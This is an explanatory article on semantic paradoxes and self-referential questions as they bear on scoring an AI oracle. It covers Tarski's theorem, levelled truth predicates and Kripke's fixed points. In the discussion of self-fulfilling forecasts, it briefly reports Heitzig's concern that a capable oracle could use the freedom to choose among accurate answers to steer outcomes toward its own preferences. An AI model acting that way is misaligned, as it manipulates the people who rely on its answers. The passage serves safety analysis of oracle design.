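# Semantic paradox and self-referential questions put to an AI oracle

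## What a truth objective asks of an oracle, and the questions that trouble it

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. A semantic paradox is a contradiction that follows from seemingly sound reasoning about truth. The standard example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false," which is false if it is true and true if it is false. We naturally want an oracle to give true answers, but some questions have no true answer or have several, and it is unclear how the oracle should respond to them or how to score it.

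*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines oracles as a way to use a superintelligent system without giving it the means to act on flawed goals. It concludes that an oracle is probably safer than a system left free to act, although it could still influence the people who read its answers. LessWrong's wiki page *Oracle AI* attributes the name to Bostrom and summarizes an early objection by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that a system that reliably picks correct beliefs out of the many incorrect ones is already pursuing a goal, and that more computing power would serve that goal.

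The most prominent version today comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Its design, the Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that estimates the probability that a given statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the Predictor so that nothing rewards it for the effects its answers have on the world. One planned use is to watch other AI systems and block actions that look harmful, as described in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a 2023 forum post, uses a looser definition of an oracle that includes generative models.

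### The truth objective

Training or selecting an oracle for truth requires a way to score its answers. The simplest truth objective is a function S that takes a question q and an answer a and returns 1 if a is a true answer to q and 0 otherwise.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes one design in which the oracle chooses from a fixed list of answers, such as the companies on a stock exchange. The implicit question is which share will do best over the coming week. People read the answer, act on it if they like, and watch the market. The oracle then scores 1 if its company came top, 0 if it came last, and something in between otherwise. The list and the scoring rule together define the question, and the score depends on both the answer and what happens after the oracle gives it.

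The rest of this section relies on the fact that the oracle's answer can affect whether a statement is true. For a yes-or-no question q, let v(q, a) be the truth value of the statement the question asks about, in a world where the oracle has answered a. Then the score S(q, yes) is 1 when v(q, yes) is true, and S(q, no) is 1 when v(q, no) is false. For most questions, v is the same whichever answer the oracle gives, so a can be left out.

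The function also needs a domain, which Bengio and colleagues limit to what they call valid statements, those that assert something either true or false. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not valid statements, but a report that a named person said "Hello!" or prefers red can be. An oracle may also answer with a probability, which is scored by how close it is to the truth. The usual choice is a proper scoring rule, which gives the oracle its best expected score when it reports the probability it believes, provided the report does not affect the outcome.

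### Six questions

All of the questions in this table are short and grammatical.

| Kind | Question | What becomes of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Is 17 a prime number? | "Yes" is right, "no" is wrong |
| Harmless self-reference | Does this question have more than three words? | "Yes" is right, "no" is wrong |
| Liar question | Is the true answer to this question "no"? | Either answer is right exactly if it is wrong |
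| Truth-teller question | Is the true answer to this question "yes"? | Either answer can be right, provided the other is wrong |
| Self-falsifying question | Will your answer to this question be "no"? | "Yes" is wrong, "no" is wrong |
| Self-referring probability | Is the probability you give this statement below 30%? | Any number below 30% is too low, any other is too high |

Self-reference alone is harmless. The question about its own length has eight words, which anyone can count, and their number does not depend on the answer.

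The liar question asks whether its own true answer is "no". If the true answer is "yes", then the answer is as the question describes, so it is "no". If the true answer is "no", then the question describes it correctly, so it is "yes". Philosophers have known this pattern since antiquity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) opens with an example: "The first sentence in this essay is a lie."

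The problem with the truth-teller question is that "yes" and "no" are both consistent answers. If "yes" is the true answer, then the statement at issue holds, so "yes" is true. If "no" is the true answer, then "yes" is not, so "no" is true. No fact about the world favours either. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026), a study of how language models judge such sentences, starts from the same contrast between "This sentence is false", which has no consistent truth value, and "This sentence is true", which has two.

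"Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" asks the oracle to forecast its own output. If it answers "yes", the forecast is wrong because it did not answer "no". If it answers "no", the forecast is also wrong, because "no" was its answer and the correct forecast was "yes". A bystander who sees the reply can easily grade it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a formal counterpart, in which a program with access to its own description asks an oracle whether the program's chance of printing 1 is above one half. The program prints 0 if the reply is 1 (yes) and prints 1 if the reply is 0 (no), so any fixed reply is wrong.

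The 30% question has the same construction with numbers in place of words. Let p be the probability that the oracle reports for the statement "The probability you give this statement is below 30%". If p is below 30%, the statement is true, and the oracle should have reported 100%. If p is 30% or higher, the statement is false, and the oracle should have reported 0%. So no value of p matches the truth of the statement.

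### Questions about truth and questions about output

The liar question and the self-falsifying question look alike, but they differ when one tries to score them. For the self-falsifying question, v(q, yes) is false and v(q, no) is true. Both values are facts about what the oracle printed, so the scores are well defined, and S(q, yes) = S(q, no) = 0.

The liar question is about its own true answer, which is also an input to the score. Let x be the score of "no". "No" is a true answer exactly when "no" is not the true answer, so x = 1 − x. The only solution is one half, which a rule that gives only 0 or 1 cannot assign. For the truth-teller question, let x be the score of "yes". The equation is then x = x, which both 0 and 1 solve. Knowing what the oracle printed doesn't help determine the score in either case.

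The liar and truth-teller questions involve semantic self-reference, a loop that runs through the concept of truth, while the self-falsifying question and the 30% question involve output-based self-reference, a loop that runs through what the oracle does. A semantic loop calls for changing either the notion of truth used for scoring or the language people may use to ask questions. An output-based loop requires no change to the notion of truth, but it does require attention to how the answer affects the thing it describes.

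The restriction to valid statements illustrates the split. It keeps out the liar question, if one accepts that there is no fact of the matter for it to report. It does not obviously keep out the self-falsifying one, because whether a system prints "no" at a given moment is as determinate as whether it rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030, which is an example of a valid statement that Bengio and colleagues give themselves. They do meet the output-based loop, in a form that runs through readers: a published price forecast can move the price. They therefore want a released probability q to satisfy

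q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate for the event y given background x, and the "do" part means that the estimate takes the effect of releasing q into account. A number that satisfies this is a fixed point, a value that the operation on the right returns unchanged. They note that there may be several such numbers or none, and the 30% statement is a case of none.

Armstrong and O'Rourke score their "counterfactual" oracle only when its answer is hidden from readers, which prevents a market prediction from affecting its own accuracy by moving the market. Hiding the answer would not resolve the paradox in "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", because the oracle produces an answer whether or not anyone reads it.

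### Four tests

Most people who developed theories of truth were not thinking about how to score a machine, so their theories need some translation before they can be applied to an oracle. Four tests provide that translation here.

For a given question, S must return one number for each answer the oracle can give. The liar question fails this test because no assignment of 0 and 1 is consistent. The truth-teller question fails because two assignments are consistent and nothing favors either one, so S is not yet a function. The self-falsifying question passes, and both answers score 0.

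**Is there a best answer?** A best answer is one that no other answer outscores. It need not be true. Both answers to the self-falsifying question score zero, so both are best. If the oracle has a finite list of answers and all of them have scores, at least one must be best, so this test can fail only when there are infinitely many answers, as with probabilities. Under a squared-error penalty, the best report on the 30% statement is exactly 30%, even though that report makes the statement false. If the wording changes from "below 30%" to "30% or below", reports just above 30% score better the closer they are to it, and none of them is best.

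Some questions have more than one true answer. An oracle asked "Will your answer to this question be 'yes'?" is correct whether it says yes or no. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives a higher-stakes example, in which a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed and her investors will read the reply. If the oracle announces 10%, the chance of success becomes 10%, and if it announces 90%, the chance becomes 90%. An answer of 80% would also be accurate, but it is unstable. The founder's question gives the oracle no grounds for choosing among these answers, yet the choice affects her startup's future. Heitzig worries that a capable system could use this freedom to steer towards outcomes it prefers.

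**Could a grader compute the score, or at least approximate it?** Even ordinary questions can fail here. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is only useful if someone tests the treatment by the time the answer has to be scored. Asking which research project to fund is harder still, and they suggest funding the oracle's pick alongside a random project and rewarding the oracle for how much better its pick did. Some mathematical questions are worse. Whether a given computer program ever halts is a matter of fact, so an answer has a definite score, but a grader may be unable to compute it, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure settles the question for every program.

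### Self-reference by accident

Refusing every question that contains words like "this question" or "your answer" would not keep out all the troublesome ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* gives a chain of four sentences in which each of the first three is the claim that the next one is true, and the last is the claim that the first is false. No sentence refers to itself, but together they form a liar paradox. Also, in a language able to describe its own sentences, the diagonal lemma, a theorem of logic, guarantees self-reference without any such words.

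Whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on the facts as much as on its wording. "It is raining, and this sentence is false", another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is false if it is dry and paradoxical if it is raining. *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, by the philosopher Kripke (1975), showed that even sentences with no visible self-reference can become paradoxical in this way. In his example, a man called Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Ordinarily, one could check this by going through Nixon's assertions. But suppose they split evenly between true and false, apart from one, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", and that Jones has said nothing else on the subject. Then Jones's remark is true if and only if it is false. Kripke concluded that inspecting a sentence's form or meaning could not separate the paradoxical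 cases from the rest.

An oracle could run into the same problem during an audit. Suppose an auditor asks, "Are most of the answers in this week's log wrong?" The log holds twelve answers, and the oracle's reply will be the thirteenth. If nine of the twelve are right, the reply cannot change the majority, and the true answer is "no". If six are right and six are wrong, the reply decides the majority. In that case, if the oracle answers "yes" and is right, seven of the thirteen answers are right, so most are not wrong and "yes" is wrong. If "yes" is wrong, seven answers are wrong, so "yes" is right. The answer is therefore a liar sentence. If the oracle instead answers "no", the answer is a truth-teller, because it is consistent either way: if it is right, seven answers are right, and if it is wrong, seven are wrong. The auditor's wording is the same in both weeks, and whether the question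 causes this problem depends on the tally the auditor was trying to find out.

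## Tarski's theorem and the hierarchy of languages

An oracle's truth objective has to be written in some language, and so do the questions people ask it. In 1933 the logician Alfred Tarski proved a theorem which implies that if the two languages are the same, and can express a modest amount of arithmetic, the objective cannot be right about every question. The proof uses a liar sentence that contains no words such as "this sentence".

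### How arithmetic refers to its own sentences

The language of elementary arithmetic has symbols for numbers, addition, multiplication and equality, and logical words such as "not", "or" and "for every". In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way for this language to refer to sentences, now known as Gödel numbering. It gives each symbol a number and combines these into a single number for each string of symbols. For example, "0" could get 1 and "=" could get 2, and the number of a string could be the product of the first few primes, each raised to the number of the symbol in that place. Then "0=0" has the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Facts about strings become facts about numbers. A string has more than five symbols, for instance, exactly when its number is divisible by 13, the sixth prime. Being a grammatical sentence is also an arithmetical property, though it takes much longer to write out. The notation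 ⌜A⌝ stands for the number of the sentence A.

The diagonal lemma follows from this. For every property ψ that the language can express, there is a sentence θ such that

θ ↔ ψ(⌜θ⌝),

where ↔ means "if and only if". So θ is equivalent to the claim that θ itself has the property.

The proof uses an operation d on numbers. If n is the number of a formula with a blank x in it, d(n) is the number of the sentence produced by putting n into the blank. The operation is mechanical, and arithmetic can express it. For any formula ψ(x), let B(x) be the formula ψ(d(x)), and let b be its number. Let θ be B(b), which is ψ(d(b)). By the definition of d, d(b) is the number of the sentence produced by putting b into B(x). That sentence is θ, so θ is equivalent to ψ(⌜θ⌝).

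Each step in the proof of the diagonal lemma is easy to check, but it is hard to see how anyone thought of the proof. *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (Salehi 2020) collects similar remarks by logicians, including Vann McGee's that the lemma has "a rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality for everyone". Kripke gives a more direct kind of self-reference, in which the string of marks "Jack is short" is itself named Jack. The string then becomes a meaningful and true sentence about itself. He saw nothing circular in this, because one can name a string of marks before interpreting it.

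### The theorem, step by step

In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski (1944) used an example to show what a truth predicate must do: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The general form is the T-schema, T(⌜A⌝) ↔ A, where T is the candidate for "is true" and A can be any sentence. Tarski regarded each instance as a partial definition of truth, covering one sentence. He counted a full definition as adequate if every instance follows from it.

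Suppose a language contains such a T for all of its own sentences.

1. Apply the diagonal lemma to the property "not T". This gives a sentence λ with λ ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝), where ¬ means "not". This λ is the liar sentence in formal dress.
2. The T-schema for λ is T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ.
3. Put the two together: T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝).
4. Either T(⌜λ⌝) holds or it does not. In both cases step 3 supplies the opposite as well, which is a contradiction.

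So the language contains no such T. The argument depends on four assumptions:

- The language can describe its own sentences well enough for the diagonal lemma. Very little arithmetic is enough. *A Reunion of Godel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser* (2022) has a proof for Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory of addition and multiplication that lacks the principle of induction.
- T belongs to the same language, so that "not T" does too.
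- The T-schema holds for every sentence of the language, including λ.
- The logic is classical, so every sentence is either true or not true, and never both.

Giving up the classical principle that every sentence is either true or not true does not by itself block the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the argument that doesn't use this principle. Assume that λ is true. Then λ holds, so λ is not true, which contradicts the assumption. Hence λ is not true. But that is equivalent to λ, so λ is also true.

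Tarski thought that the consequences of changing logic were too drastic to consider, so he gave up languages that contain their own truth predicate. He did not call English inconsistent, because he thought the question of its consistency has no exact meaning. English has no exact rules about what counts as a sentence or what one may assert.

Banning λ would not avoid the theorem, because Salehi describes proofs that never use the diagonal lemma. One proof supposes that a language can express truth for its own sentences. It could then also express "this formula picks out the number n and no other". There are only finitely many formulas below any given length, so some numbers have no definition that short, and one of these numbers is the smallest. But "the smallest number with no definition shorter than the limit" is itself a definition. In Salehi's version, it has 24 + 5ℓ symbols and the limit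 is 6ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its main component. The definition is therefore shorter than the limit, which is a contradiction. Someone could ask an oracle for this number without mentioning the oracle, its answer or the word "true".

### The same theorem for an oracle

Let L be the language in which people ask questions. For each sentence A of L there is a question, "Is it the case that A?" Suppose L contains the expression "'yes' is the correct answer to question q", and that, for every A, "yes" is the correct answer to the question whether A if and only if A. Then this expression defines a truth predicate for L. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "'Yes' is not the correct answer to the question whether this sentence holds", and the contradiction follows as before.

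Suppose someone builds a grader G, a program that takes any yes-or-no question about arithmetic and gives the answer "yes" a score of 1 or 0. Arithmetic can describe what any program does, so "G gives 'yes' a 1 on question x" is a formula of arithmetic. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence γ equivalent to the claim that G does not give "yes" a 1 on the question whether γ. If G gives it a 1, then γ is false and G has rewarded a wrong answer. If G gives it a 0, then γ is true and G has marked down a right one. γ is not paradoxical, because it has a definite truth value, but G scores it wrongly. The same construction produces such a sentence for any other program that grades these questions, however sophisticated.

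The same argument applies to scoring rules that no computer could run, as long as arithmetic can express them. In this respect Tarski's theorem goes further than Turing's result about halting, because arithmetic can define which programs halt but not which of its own sentences are true.

### What a stronger language can do

The theorem does not rule out defining truth for L in another language, and Tarski did this for a range of formal languages. He called the language under discussion the object language and the language used to discuss it the metalanguage.

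Tarski defined the truth of a sentence in terms of its parts. "Not A" is true if A is not, and "A or B" is true if at least one of them is. This doesn't work directly for "for every x, …", because what follows is a fragment such as "x is even", which is neither true nor false until x has a value. Tarski therefore first defined satisfaction, a relation between objects and fragments (the number 4 satisfies "x is even"), and then defined a true sentence as one that everything satisfies.

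The metalanguage has to include the object language or a translation of it, and it needs a name for each of the object language's expressions. It must also be what Tarski called "essentially richer", meaning that it has more logical resources. For example, it might generalize over collections of things when the object language can generalize only over the things themselves. Tarski held that this extra strength is necessary and sufficient for defining truth. Without it, one can usually reinterpret the metalanguage inside the object language, and the liar paradox returns.

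Tarski had reached this view in stages, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006). In 1933 he used a single logical framework for all his metalanguages and found a language for which his method failed. By his theorem, it failed because that language was already as strong as the framework. In a 1935 postscript he allowed stronger frameworks, which could handle that language.

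A metalanguage can still contain a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not a true sentence of the object language. That sentence is simply true, because it does not belong to the object language.

*Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, calls metalanguages the most popular response to Tarski's theorem. The paper instead proposes letting a language assign probabilities, rather than truth values, to its own sentences.

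### An oracle with levels

Tarski's remedy suggests a design for an oracle. The base question language, L₀, has no words for truth or correctness. L₁ adds to L₀ a predicate "true₁", which applies only to sentences of L₀. L₂ adds to L₁ a predicate "true₂", which applies to sentences of L₁, including those already in L₀, and so on. An oracle of level n accepts only questions in Lₙ. Its grader is defined in Lₙ₊₁ and scores "yes" as 1 exactly when the statement in question is true₍ₙ₊₁₎.

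In the auditor's example from the previous section, the week's log holds twelve answers to level-0 questions, six right and six wrong, and the auditor asks, "Are most of the answers in this week's log wrong?" In the level system "wrong" needs a subscript, and with the subscript 1 it covers only answers to level-0 questions. The oracle's reply answers a level-1 question, so it is not counted. Six out of twelve is not most, so the correct reply is "no", and a grader at level 2 gives it a 1. To include that reply, the auditor has to ask, "Are most of the thirteen answers wrong₂?" Seven are right, so the correct reply is again "no", and a grader at level 3 confirms it. Neither question is a liar or a truth-teller, because the reply to each is one level too high to be included in the count.

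Even the liar question has an ordinary answer. At level 1 it reads "Is the true₁ answer to this question 'no'?" Level-1 questions have no true₁ answers, so the correct answer is "no", which is true₂ but not true₁. The truth-teller question also has "no" as its only correct answer. Sher (2022), in *A new defense of Tarski's solution to the liar paradox*, reads Tarski more strictly and treats such sentences as ill-formed. An oracle built on that reading would refuse both questions.

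For questions about truth, the design passes three of the four tests: every answer has one score, some answer is best, and only one answer is correct. It doesn't help with questions about the oracle's output. "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" contains no word for truth, so it is a level-0 question, and both answers still score 0. The design also doesn't make the score easier for a grader to compute, which is the fourth test. Tarski's method defines truth but gives no procedure for finding out what is true, and level-0 questions include whether a given program halts.

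### Nixon, Dean and the missing subscripts

Philosophers often complain that the hierarchy is ad hoc, with no justification except that it blocks the liar. Sher replies that it reflects what judging truth involves, since calling a thought correct requires a standpoint from which one can see both the thought and the part of the world it is about. Whether or not this works as a general account of truth, the complaint has little force in the case of an oracle, because its designers need a grader anyway and it is natural for the grader to have resources that the questions lack.

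A more damaging objection is that ordinary English has one word "true", with no subscripts. A defender can say that speakers attach the subscript silently, according to context and intention. Kripke answered with an example from the Watergate scandal, which had brought down President Nixon the year before. Someone who says "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false" would have to choose a level above everything Nixon said. But Nixon may have said of his aides John Dean and H. R. Haldeman that "Dean is a liar", or that "Haldeman told the truth when he said that Dean lied". The level of such remarks depends on what Dean said, and so on. The speaker doesn't know all this, and may choose a level too low to cover everything Nixon said.

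In his next case, no assignment of levels works. Dean says, "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false," and Nixon says, "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false." Each means to include the other's remark, so in the hierarchy each remark would have to be at a higher level than the other. Yet people can often work out who is right. If Dean has made at least one true statement about Watergate besides this one, Nixon's remark is false, whether or not Dean's is true. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, then Dean's remark is true.

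Two oracles that check each other would raise the same difficulty. Suppose oracle B has correctly reported a reactor's temperature. Someone asks oracle A whether all of B's answers about the reactor are wrong, and asks B the same about A. The correct answer for A is "no", because B's temperature report was right. If A gives that answer, the correct answer for B is also "no", because A has now got something right. Although these questions produce no paradox, a level system must either refuse one of them or exclude one oracle's reply from the answers that the other oracle is asked to judge.

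Sher answers objections from ordinary language by saying that describing English is not the only worthwhile aim of a theory of truth. This is reasonable for logic and mathematics, where people can write in the subscripts, but it is less help for an oracle that takes questions from the public.

### Questions about every level

Someone who wants to rely on an oracle may well ask it, "Are all your answers true?" No level of the hierarchy can express this question in full, because "true" at level n covers only answers to questions from lower levels, and so never covers the reply itself. Introducing "true at some level" brings the paradox back, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Even a harmless generalization can be hard to express. Take "snow is white", "it is true that snow is white", "it is true that it is true that snow is white", and so on forever. Kripke observed in 1975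 that asserting that all of these are true requires a level above all the finite ones, and that nobody had yet properly worked out such levels.

In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) finds the same loss in languages that have a hierarchy of probabilities instead of truth predicates. Such languages cannot express the claim that Annie is sure Billy is undecided about something, because it generalizes over everything Billy might have beliefs about. A language that treats probability as an ordinary predicate of sentences can express this claim, but if it also includes standard arithmetic, the diagonal lemma applies and the language has sentences about their own probabilities.

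Sher points out that set theorists cannot generalize over all sets in the way they generalize over the members of one set, and nobody rejects set theory for that. The rules for "and", "not" and "every" are also the same at each level, so a person who has followed the first few levels understands them all. An oracle's designers can add that if the oracle accepts questions only up to level 3, a grader at level 4 can state in one sentence that every answer the oracle gives is true, and the designers can make that their goal. But the oracle itself cannot answer whether all its answers are true, which is a loss for anyone who hoped to learn about its reliability by asking it.

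### Which questions to refuse

If people write their questions in a formal language with subscripts, the oracle's gatekeeper can be a simple program that rejects questions whose subscripts are too high. English questions have no subscripts, so the gatekeeper has to supply them. A rule that rejects every question containing "true", "false" or "wrong" would block "Is it true that the bridge is closed?" but allow "Did the minister mislead parliament?", which is also about whether statements were true.

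The philosopher Tyler Burge proposed in 1979 that context sets the level of "true" in the hierarchy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a speaker implicitly picks a level at which the conversation makes sense. *A Contextual-Hierarchical Approach to Truth and the Liar Paradox* (Glanzberg 2004) develops a formal theory that also combines context with a hierarchy. *Burge's Contextual Theory of Truth* criticizes how Burge's theory handles a strengthened liar, the "Super-Liar".

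For an oracle, Burge's idea would mean reading each question at the lowest level that covers everything it is about. That works for the auditor, provided that the gatekeeper first checks what kinds of answers the log holds. To assign a level to "Are Nixon's statements about Watergate mostly false?", the gatekeeper has to find out what Nixon said, what the people he mentioned said, and so on, which is much of the work of answering the question.

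Kripke thought we had to choose between two options. If a sentence's level is fixed in advance, no fact can make it paradoxical, but Dean and Nixon cannot talk about each other as they intend. If its level depends on the facts, some sentences will have no level, and we have to allow sentences that are neither true nor false. Kripke's own theory takes the second option.

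## Kripke's fixed points and the answer "undefined"

In Kripke's theory, a language has one word for truth, which applies to all its own sentences, and some of those sentences are neither true nor false. Other philosophers had already proposed such gaps, but Kripke complained that they had offered suggestions rather than theories, since almost none had defined a language exactly and shown that it could contain its own truth predicate. His 1975 paper did both, and *Kripke on Truth* calls it the most influential publication on truth and paradox since Tarski's.

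Kripke imagines explaining "true" to someone who has never met the word. He tells the learner to call a sentence true exactly when she would assert it, and to deny that it is true exactly when she would deny it. At first she can apply this rule only to sentences that do not mention truth, such as "Snow is white". But suppose the *New York Daily News* printed "Snow is white" on 7 October 1971. Once she calls that sentence true, she can also assert "Some sentence printed in the Daily News that day is true", and then call this second sentence true as well. By continuing in this way, she can evaluate most sentences that mention truth, but not "This sentence is true", because she could call it true only if she already asserted it, and she has no other grounds for asserting it.

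### How gaps behave

An ordinary predicate such as "is prime" is either true or false of each thing. Kripke interprets the truth predicate T by two sets that do not overlap. The extension E contains the sentences that T is true of. The anti-extension A contains the sentences that T is false of, along with everything that is not a sentence. T is undefined for any sentence in neither set.

Compound sentences then need rules for parts that have no value. Kripke mostly uses the strong Kleene tables, named for the logician Stephen Kleene:

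| P | Q | not P | P and Q | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | undefined | false | undefined | true |
| false | undefined | true | false | undefined |
| undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

When both parts have values, the usual rules apply. "Every" works like a long "and", so one false instance makes an "every" sentence false, and "some" works like a long "or". If L is the liar sentence, "17 is prime or L" is true. "L or not L" is undefined, because both halves are undefined and the table uses only their values. Kripke insists that "undefined" is not a third truth value. He compares undefined sentences to arithmetical expressions that name no number, and notes that conventions for handling such expressions do not change arithmetic.

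### From one stage to the next

For any pair (E, A), let E′ be the set of sentences that are true when (E, A) interprets T, and let A′ contain the sentences that are false under that interpretation, together with everything that is not a sentence. Let φ be the operation that takes (E, A) to (E′, A′). If T means "true" for its own language, then T must be true of exactly the true sentences and false of exactly the false ones, so (E, A) must be a fixed point of φ, meaning that φ(E, A) = (E, A).

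Kripke finds a fixed point by starting at stage 0, where E and A are both empty, and applying φ repeatedly. In the Kleene tables, changing an "undefined" part to "true" or "false" never alters an entry that was already true or false, so enlarging E and A can give values to more sentences but cannot change an existing value. Stage 1 extends stage 0, which is empty, so stage 2 extends stage 1, and so on. A sentence that becomes true or false therefore keeps that value at every later stage. Without gaps the process would not settle. If T were false of every sentence outside E, the liar would be true at stage 0, which would put it into E and make it false at stage 1, then true again at stage 2.

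Stage ω follows all the finite stages, and its sets contain everything added to E or A at any finite stage. The process then continues with stages ω+1, ω+2 and beyond. Stage ω matters for the sequence that caused trouble for Tarski's hierarchy: "snow is white", "it is true that snow is white" and so on. Each sentence in the sequence gets its value one stage after the previous one, and the claim that all of them are true gets its value at stage ω.

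The process has to stop, because every stage that is not a fixed point adds at least one permanent verdict, and the sentences eventually run out. It stops at the least fixed point, meaning that every other fixed point includes all its verdicts. To see this, let F be any fixed point. F extends stage 0, since stage 0 is empty. If F extends some stage, then applying φ to both shows that φ(F), which is F, extends the next stage. F also extends any stage that combines earlier stages it extends, so it extends them all. Fitting (1986), in *Notes on the Mathematical Aspects of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, avoids infinite stages in the main proof by defining the least fixed point as the intersection of all sets closed under the rules.

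In any fixed point, a sentence A and the sentence T(⌜A⌝) are both true, both false or both undefined. Tarski's contradiction does not follow, because the liar's instance of the T-schema, T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ, is undefined. The version of the argument that does not assume that every sentence is true or not true also fails. Since λ can be undefined, deriving a contradiction from λ does not prove ¬T(⌜λ⌝).

### Five sentences

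1. "17 is a prime number" is true, or sentence 2 is true.
2. Sentence 2 is not true.
3. Sentence 3 is true.
4. Sentence 5 is true.
5. Sentence 4 is not true, or sentence 5 is true.

At stage 0, T is undefined for everything, so all five sentences are undefined. "17 is a prime number" does not mention truth and is already true. At stage 1, T is true of it, so the first half of sentence 1 is true, and this makes sentence 1 true whatever the value of sentence 2. Each of the other four applies T only to sentences that had no value at stage 0, so they remain undefined. At stage 2, T is also true of sentence 1, but none of the other four mentions sentence 1, so they remain undefined at this stage and every later one.

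Sentence 2 is the liar and sentence 3 is the truth-teller. Sentences 4 and 5 form a cycle that has exactly one solution in ordinary two-valued logic. If sentence 5 were false, sentence 4 would be false too, and that would make sentence 5 true. So sentence 5 is true, and therefore sentence 4 is as well. A person can find this solution by supposing that sentence 5 is false and deriving a contradiction, but Kripke's process only works forward from values it already has.

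*Phantom Paradoxes* gives a cycle of three sentences. A is "B is true", B is "C is false", and C is "A is false and B is true". The only consistent assignment makes A and B true and C false, but again the process gives no sentence a value. The paper compares this to solving x = 2x − 3 by repeatedly substituting 2x − 3 for x, which never ends, although x = 3 is a solution.

Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value at the least fixed point, and defines its level as the first stage at which it has one. Sentence 1 is grounded with level 1, and the other four are ungrounded. These levels replace Tarski's subscripts, but they depend on the facts, so nobody has to assign them in advance. In the earlier example of two oracles that judge each other's answers about a reactor, the statement about B becomes false at stage 1 and the statement about A at stage 2, so both questions get an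 answer.

### Other fixed points

Suppose the process starts with the truth-teller already in E. At the next stage it is true, so it stays in E, and the process ends at a different fixed point, where the truth-teller is true. If it starts in A instead, the process ends at a fixed point where it is false. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, a course handout from MIT, constructs infinitely many truth-tellers, each of which can be true, false or undefined independently of the others. There are therefore as many fixed points as there are real numbers. *On the Weak Kleene Scheme in Kripke's Theory of Truth* (Cain and Damnjanovic, 1991) lists this as a well-known fact about the strong Kleene version.

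Kripke uses these other fixed points to separate the liar from the truth-teller. A sentence is paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point, as with the liar. The truth-teller is ungrounded but not paradoxical.

A fixed point is maximal if no other fixed point extends it. Every fixed point extends to a maximal one, but there is no largest fixed point, because none can extend both a fixed point where the truth-teller is true and one where it is false. A fixed point is intrinsic if it never conflicts with another fixed point about the truth value of a sentence. There is a largest intrinsic fixed point, which Kripke describes as the largest interpretation of truth that makes no arbitrary choices.

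Sentences 4 and 5 are both true in the largest intrinsic fixed point, because no fixed point makes either of them false and making them true requires no decision about anything else. "Sentence 3 is true or sentence 3 is not true" is not true there, although no fixed point makes it false either. Under the Kleene tables it can be true only if sentence 3 has a value, and giving sentence 3 a value is an arbitrary choice. Walsh (2024), in *Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth*, proves that in general the values a sentence takes across the fixed points determine whether it is grounded or paradoxical, but not whether it has an intrinsic value.

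### Supervaluation

The Kleene tables leave some harmless sentences undefined. The MIT handout's example is "Every true sentence is true". One of its instances, "If the liar is true, the liar is true", is undefined, so the generalization is undefined too. *Supervaluations, truth, and intuitionistic logic* (2025) presents the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's method of supervaluation as the remedy.

The completions of a pair (E, A) are all the ways of assigning every remaining sentence to one set or the other. A sentence counts as true if ordinary two-valued logic makes it true under all the completions, and as false if it makes it false under all of them. "L or not L" is true under every completion, so it counts as true, even though neither L nor "not L" does. Enlarging E and A only removes completions, so a sentence that was true under all of them remains true. This process therefore also reaches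 a least fixed point.

Kripke considers three choices of completions, which *Axiomatic theories of supervaluational truth* (2024) labels VB, VC and MC. VB allows every completion. VC allows only those in which E never contains both a sentence and its negation. MC also requires E to be maximal consistent, meaning that it contains every sentence or its negation and no contradiction follows from it. Under MC, "For every sentence, either it or its negation is true" is true, although the liar and its negation have no value. Kripke advised caution in interpreting this result. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) points out that at least one admissible completion must exist at every stage. If a stage had none, every sentence would vacuously be true under all of them.

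The restricted versions can handle some reasoning by cases. Take four new sentences:

- (a) 17 is an even number.
- (b) Sentence d is true.
- (c) Sentence d is not true.
- (d) At least two of sentences a, b and c are not true.

Sentence a is not true, and at least one of b and c is not true because they contradict each other. Therefore d is true, which makes b true and c false. The Kleene tables leave b, c and d undefined, but under VC no completion puts both b and c into E, so d becomes true at stage 1. *Denotation version of Gupta's puzzle*, a mailing-list post, discusses a similar group of five sentences with only one self-confirming assignment. Its author accepts that assignment but notes that many theories give three of the sentences the same status as the liar.

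VC leaves sentences 4 and 5 undefined, but MC makes them true. Sentence 4 is "Sentence 5 is true", which is also the second half of sentence 5, so any maximal consistent set that contains sentence 4 also contains sentence 5. This makes sentence 5 true at stage 0.

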